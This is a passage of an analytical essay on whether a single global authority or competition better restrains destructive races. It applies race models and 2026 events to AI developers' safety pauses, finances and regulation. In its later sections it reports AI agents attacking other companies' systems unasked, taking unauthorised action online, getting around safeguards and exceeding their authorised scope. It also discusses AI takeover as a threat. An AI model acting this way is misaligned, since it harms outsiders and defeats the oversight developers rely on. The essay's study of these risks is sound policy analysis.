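The human body shows how one authority can restrain many competitors. Alexander lists cancer among his traps, because a cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows its neighbours and eventually kills the body they all need. The immune system usually stops such cells, and most people live for decades without cancer. But cancer still causes about one in six deaths worldwide. Humanity survives these deaths because there are other bodies, but there would be no other singleton to take over if one failed.

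Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to police itself. He suggests separate taxes for different kinds of minds and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. If the singleton spread into space, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

Whether such rules would hold depends on who makes them. Influence over a world government's laws would be the most valuable prize any company could win. Hanson warns in his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* that without outside rivals, politicians would be freer to fight over shares of existing wealth and to silence critics. A superintelligent gardener might avoid such fights, but only if its own parts did not start competing with each other.

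Some competition inside a singleton would be welcome. The singleton could let bakers compete for customers and candidates compete for votes, and step in when bakers began to poison the bread or candidates began to rig the count. Assadi would consider that a chosen future, because somebody set up the contest for a purpose.

### Decay, tyranny and permanent mistakes

Hanson's main worry in that post is that a world government might decay as other complex systems do. Large computer programs become harder to change as their parts grow more entangled, until somebody replaces them. Legal systems also become more complicated, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. He suggests that keeping a world government simple and modular might help.

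The analogies lead to different predictions. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die in a given year. States are a closer analogy to a world government, and Marten Scheffer and colleagues found in 2023 that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. But those states had neighbours and rebels ready to replace them. A world government could decay just as badly and still survive, because there would be nobody outside it to take over.

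In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily because it would face no outside threats. But he expects the first attempt at world government to fail, since it would promise too much and could not unite people against a foreign enemy. He advises supporters to learn to run large organisations better before they try. Better management would bring its own danger, though. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might block every rival while humanity died out in comfort.

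Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would have no neighbours or rivals to limit the harm it did. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, copy their neighbours' technology or point to a better-run country as a reason for reform, and other states can overtake or invade it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, likewise objects that people harmed by a world government could not leave it, and that voters would understand its policies even less than they understand their own country's.

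Suppose ten states of equal size each have a 10 percent chance of falling under a tyrant. On average, a tenth of the world's people will live under tyranny, the same as if a single world state had a 10 percent chance. But if the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fall is one in ten billion, so at least one free state will almost certainly remain to help the others recover.

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gives a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and survive for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008), where he admitted that it involved guesswork. He fears that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make a lasting tyranny more likely.

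The main totalitarian regimes have not lasted long. Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. A regime with a one in 69 chance of falling each year would have about a one in two million chance of lasting a thousand years. Caplan's estimate therefore holds only if something makes future regimes far more stable than past ones.

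Technology could help a single authority last by removing the need for succession. If each ruler reigns for 25 years, a thousand-year regime must survive about forty changes of leader. Even if each successor had a 98 percent chance of keeping the system intact, the regime's chance of lasting would be less than even. A ruler who did not age, or a machine with fixed goals, would not need a successor. Surveillance could also help by exposing opponents before they organised. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* still describes such a regime as hard to achieve, because it would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

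Stability is thus a benefit only if the singleton is good or can be corrected. Bostrom himself says that creating a singleton might make a permanent, global tyranny more likely, and that even if his argument is right, it does not settle what anyone should do now.

### Control and letting go

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the wish for a gardener in a series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He observes that Alexander describes the trade-off between chaos and tyranny fairly and then chooses to risk tyranny. Before accepting that risk, Carlsmith would want to know how much goodness handicaps a competitor, how well very intelligent minds will coordinate by default, and where the economy would go if people left it alone.

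Carlsmith also notices that people who fear an AI seizing the universe for its own purposes sometimes hope to have an AI seize it for theirs. If minds are just goals plus the power to pursue them, the only thing wrong with the hostile AI is its goals. Carlsmith thinks this picture leaves out what people have learned from tyrants, many of whom were sure they meant well. Individual rights and the separation of powers came partly from that experience, and they offer some protection even when nobody can tell in advance whose goals are wrong.

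Carlsmith shares much of the fear of AI, and he does not conclude that people should trust competition instead of a single authority. He rejects the view that whatever wins deserves to win, since it would approve of a victor who put people in camps. But not everyone who wants power wants all of it. Somebody who would be satisfied with one galaxy has little reason to risk a war for the rest, so a world of several powers might be less dangerous than it seems to people who assume everyone's ambition is boundless.

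### Narrow authority

One way to reduce the danger is to give the authority very few rules to enforce. On the lake, it would check filters and leave everything else to the farmers. For Bostrom's purposes, it might only need to tax or limit certain kinds of copied minds.

An authority with few rules may still need enormous power. To limit copying, it would have to know what every large computer was running and be able to stop anyone who disobeyed. Carlsmith raises this problem about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. Yudkowsky illustrates the power required with the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he does not advocate this. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that power could do.

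Rival powers might try to build an enforcer together, so that none of them controlled it. Assadi describes a proposal for "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement between the parties that designed them. But one party might hide a flaw in the design. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked legitimate but could be fooled. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads.

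### Shared power with taxes

Another way is to divide control of the authority among many people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that this could produce better results as well as lower the risk of tyranny. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, even if they don't personally benefit.

In Forethought's example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's satisfaction is:

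*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

Here *x* is what the person spends on basic needs, and *y* is what he spends on something only he values, such as simulations of himself. *g* is the total that everyone spends on a shared good, such as new communities of happy people. The table shows how the money would be spent.

| | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
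| Equal wealth, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal wealth, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone gets five billion times as much satisfaction from a dollar spent on his private projects as from a dollar spent on the shared good. But if a tax takes a dollar from each of the ten billion people, each gains 0.05 units of satisfaction, twice what they would get from spending the dollar privately. They would therefore vote for the tax, and each person's satisfaction would rise from 260 to 505. If only four billion people owned all the wealth, taxing each of them a dollar would give each 0.02 units, so they would prefer their private projects.

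Alexander's single scale from anarchy to tyranny leaves out the difference between how widely people share power and whether their decisions bind everyone. In this example, a dictatorship and an uncoordinated society both spend nothing on what everyone values, while a democracy that can collect taxes spends nearly everything on it.

Forethought chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends on what people want. If people spend a fixed share of their income on shared goods whatever the price, as they roughly seem to today, coordination would not increase that share. With some other preferences, spreading wealth more widely would reduce the share. A majority could also agree on something worthless or cruel, or tax a minority for a good the minority does not value.

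Voluntary contracts would avoid that coercion, but each person would still gain by letting others contribute to the shared good. Forethought adds that advanced technology might create a new way to cheat, since people could alter their own minds to stop caring about that good, which would leave them no reason to contribute.

If one government collected such taxes from everyone and no rival could challenge it, it would be a singleton, even if it were democratic. Its citizens would have nowhere else to go if the democracy failed. Bostrom suggests a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself, so that people could compare them and perhaps move. That would restore some of the protection of separate countries, but regions competing for residents and businesses could also undercut one another's taxes and safety rules. The central authority would have to decide which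 kinds of competition to stop, and the regions would need enough power to resist if it tried to stop all of them.

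## The race between AI developers as a test of each restraint

No single authority governs the companies racing to build the most capable AI. A developer that spends less time testing its models and securing its computers can release the next model sooner, so competitors in this race have an incentive to give up safety. In 2026 several developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and what they did next shows how well each restraint works.

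### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

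A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

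*se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.

Now suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just below *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30 percent of full precautions and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Doubling its lead would double its safety level.

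The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without losing its lead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks.

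In the model, less enmity between developers always helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a commitment by developers to share extremely large profits, which would make losing the race less costly.

The model assumes that the teams choose once, that the race has a finishing line and that only the winner's precautions matter. It has no customers, courts or regulators. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by contrast, developers compete over many rounds, and one that ignores safety may be found out and lose its customers. An unsafe developer that worked one and a half times as fast as its only rival would win 60 percent of the market instead of 50. If we ignore the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, it would do better to take precautions once the chance of exposure exceeds one in six. *To regulate or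 not* (2019) likewise finds that in a long race, few developers remain unsafe if exposure or disaster is likely enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position and the opponent's behaviour both influenced unsafe choices. These findings fit the model's prediction that weak teams cut corners, but they are limited evidence about companies because they came from exploratory analysis of a short game in which players risked harm only to themselves.

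### When safety pays

Drug companies also race to be first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the most plausible reason is that customers, courts and regulators make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI.

Customers can't easily tell whether a model is safe, and even its developer may not fully understand it. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way to find out if one accident could be catastrophic. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product.

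Courts can make a developer pay for harm it causes, but only up to what the developer is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. Regulators may struggle to judge the technology, and a developer can move to a country with looser rules. If progress came in a sudden leap, a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone could respond.

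Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth so much. Later entrants can often learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and the race may have no finishing line. They expect developers to cooperate more readily when they trust one another, gain a lot from mutual caution and lose a lot from mutual recklessness. It also helps if a developer loses little by being cautious alone and gains little by cheating. Developers that cooperated on safety could still compete on everything else.

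### Chips, memory and electricity

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's listed risks included disruptions to power grids and its dependence on TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips. AI chips also need fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three companies.

A chip shortage could slow every developer without making the race less intense. Suppose five developers each want 100,000 chips, but factories can supply only 250,000 in total. If each developer gets 50,000, they all take longer to build their next model, but their relative positions stay the same. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, they still have the same reason to cut corners on safety. The delay is useful only if safety researchers and governments can make progress during it.

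Suppliers are unlikely to divide scarce chips equally. Richer developers can outbid the others, so a shortage may change who leads. Caution also slows developers more during a shortage, because testing a model uses chips that could be training the next one.

Hardware limits have not stopped AI from becoming much cheaper. According to Morningstar figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent from the end of 2024 to autumn 2026. Better methods and price competition could explain the drop even if chips were scarce. But shortages will hold AI back only if they outweigh such improvements.

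Securing chips also creates pressure to keep going. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion renting chips and servers, however its business performs. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $1 billion a week. If a company with those bills shut down completely for six weeks, it would still owe $5 billion to $7 billion for idle machines. Pausing only the training of a new model costs less, because the same chips can serve customers or run safety tests.

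### Abundant capital

Anthropic has had enough money to be cautious. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In the quarter ending then, it made an operating profit of $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Its reserves could have covered operating costs at that rate for about three years without any sales. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

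But a developer can always use more money to buy more chips, train a better model and attract more customers, unlike Alexander's rats, which had no use for more food once they had a full litter.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing. Mowshowitz reads the company's IPO filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

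New models also matter for sales. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A developer with three years of reserves could survive a long pause but might have few customers left at the end.

Anthropic's ownership gives its managers some protection from impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company that the co-founders organised, with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The law also requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Under these arrangements, the founders are as free to race as they are to be cautious.

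### Customers after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems without being asked to. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents. If customers were a strong restraint on unsafe development, these events should have cost the two companies sales.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from press reports rather than the company's filing. Growth slowed from well over 100 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, but Mowshowitz attributes this to weaker models, problems with data retention and perhaps the season. He adds that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which had the more serious incident.

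Anthropic also reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Some might have spent more without the incidents, but the figures show no sign of a boycott.

The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. It plans to delay its own share sale until 2027, and press reports of its annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) have relied on unnamed sources. Such figures can't show whether OpenAI lost particular customers because of the incidents.

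Customers had little reason to leave, since the agents had harmed outsiders rather than them. A business that uses Claude to write software gets the same software whether or not an agent broke into someone else's computers during a test. The incidents could still hurt developers through new laws or public anger. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that an accident at any developer could bring a backlash against the whole industry. This shared risk gives developers a reason to agree on precautions but weakens each one's reason to act alone. If five developers are equally likely to cause such an accident, a developer that makes itself perfectly safe removes only a fifth of the danger to its business.

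Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected about the responsible practice that made them choose Anthropic. He writes that rivals almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. He calls this a race to the top, and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

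In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that Anthropic runs two races at once, because staying near the front to influence its rivals also encourages them to build powerful AI faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension. The pressure from recruits also depends on developers needing scarce human researchers, so it would weaken if AI did more of the research.

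### Pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor report, explains that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, since in that model a leader can take precautions without losing the race only in proportion to its lead.

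Yet developers held back several times in the same year:

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | Until it had better safeguards |
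| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' August pauses, which came after agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet. OpenAI stopped more training in September after another model got around its safeguards, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

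The race model allows for some caution, unlike the case of the selfish fish farmers, who would never do this, because a team also suffers from a disaster that it causes. A leader can use part of its lead to take precautions, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third of the four-month gap that the research institute Epoch AI finds between the best closed models and those anyone can download. But no seller of closed models has stayed in front for long. Both companies slowed down with strong rivals close behind, which the model does not predict.

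The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially striking because OpenAI had already paid to develop it. But an agent that exceeds its instructions may also be a bad product, and releasing it could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI kept selling an earlier version of Astra, and within weeks Mowshowitz was looking ahead to GPT-6.2. The decision shows that a developer will give up a release, but not that it will accept falling behind its competitors.

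Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's delay. Only Anthropic knew the original date for the training run and decides when its precautions are good enough. It kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

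The delay was probably real. Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed training for more than a month to protect its models from theft, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the lost time.

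Preventing theft also protects Anthropic's business, so the delay was partly self-interested. It still has value as a restraint, since customers and physical limits also restrain companies through self-interest. The greater weakness is that each company set the length of its own pause. Developers have shown that they will accept delays of weeks or a few months while their sales are growing quickly, but a delay of several years would be a much harder test.

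### From pledges to law

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for government support of an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but it did not limit what anyone could build. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. One response quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* proposed using the extra time to understand models better and to give independent auditors more practice.

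Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make models safer. He proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
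- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own to working with the evaluators and has begun to do so. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could check a pause that outsiders can't see, which would answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint.

The second step needs government help partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. OpenAI supported a slowdown too. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare agreement between major developers but notes that other forces were still pushing for speed.

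The race model suggests that openness may have a drawback, since teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks. Evaluators could limit this by reporting whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, but not how capable its next model is. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy makes public debate about the dangers harder. Secrecy would also help a developer break an agreement unnoticed.

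On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and an outside auditor but is voluntary. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the accord may increase trust but does little to reduce what a developer gains by cheating.

Some laws bind developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, or about $1 billion for Anthropic at its pace of sales in the first half of the year. The European fine is a more serious threat, but neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI.

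Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in November Amodei called for laws requiring a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, though Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

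Such a wait would slow development more as AI research became faster. If a developer needs nine months to build each new generation, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by a third. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. With the wait, a developer could complete at most about four generations a year, however good its AI became.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but this wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, so the rule could be easy to evade. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. At the start of December, both companies' plans for the industry were still proposals.

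### Rivals in other countries

American law can't stop developers in China. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI. The channel and talks could help them respond to an accident, but they do not limit what either country may build.

Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks an authoritarian state must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement. In the race model, the restrictions could make American developers safer by increasing their lead. They could also make China less willing to cooperate, an effect the model cannot represent.

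In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that a domestic slowdown would be too short. He thinks making advanced AI very safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

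The table from the race model shows that a domestic agreement might remove only part of the danger. Suppose four American developers and one Chinese developer know one another's capabilities and consider losing as bad as a disaster. If the Americans acted as a single team, the number of competitors would fall from five to two, and the chance of disaster would fall from 67 to 42 percent. The remaining danger would come from the race between the two countries.
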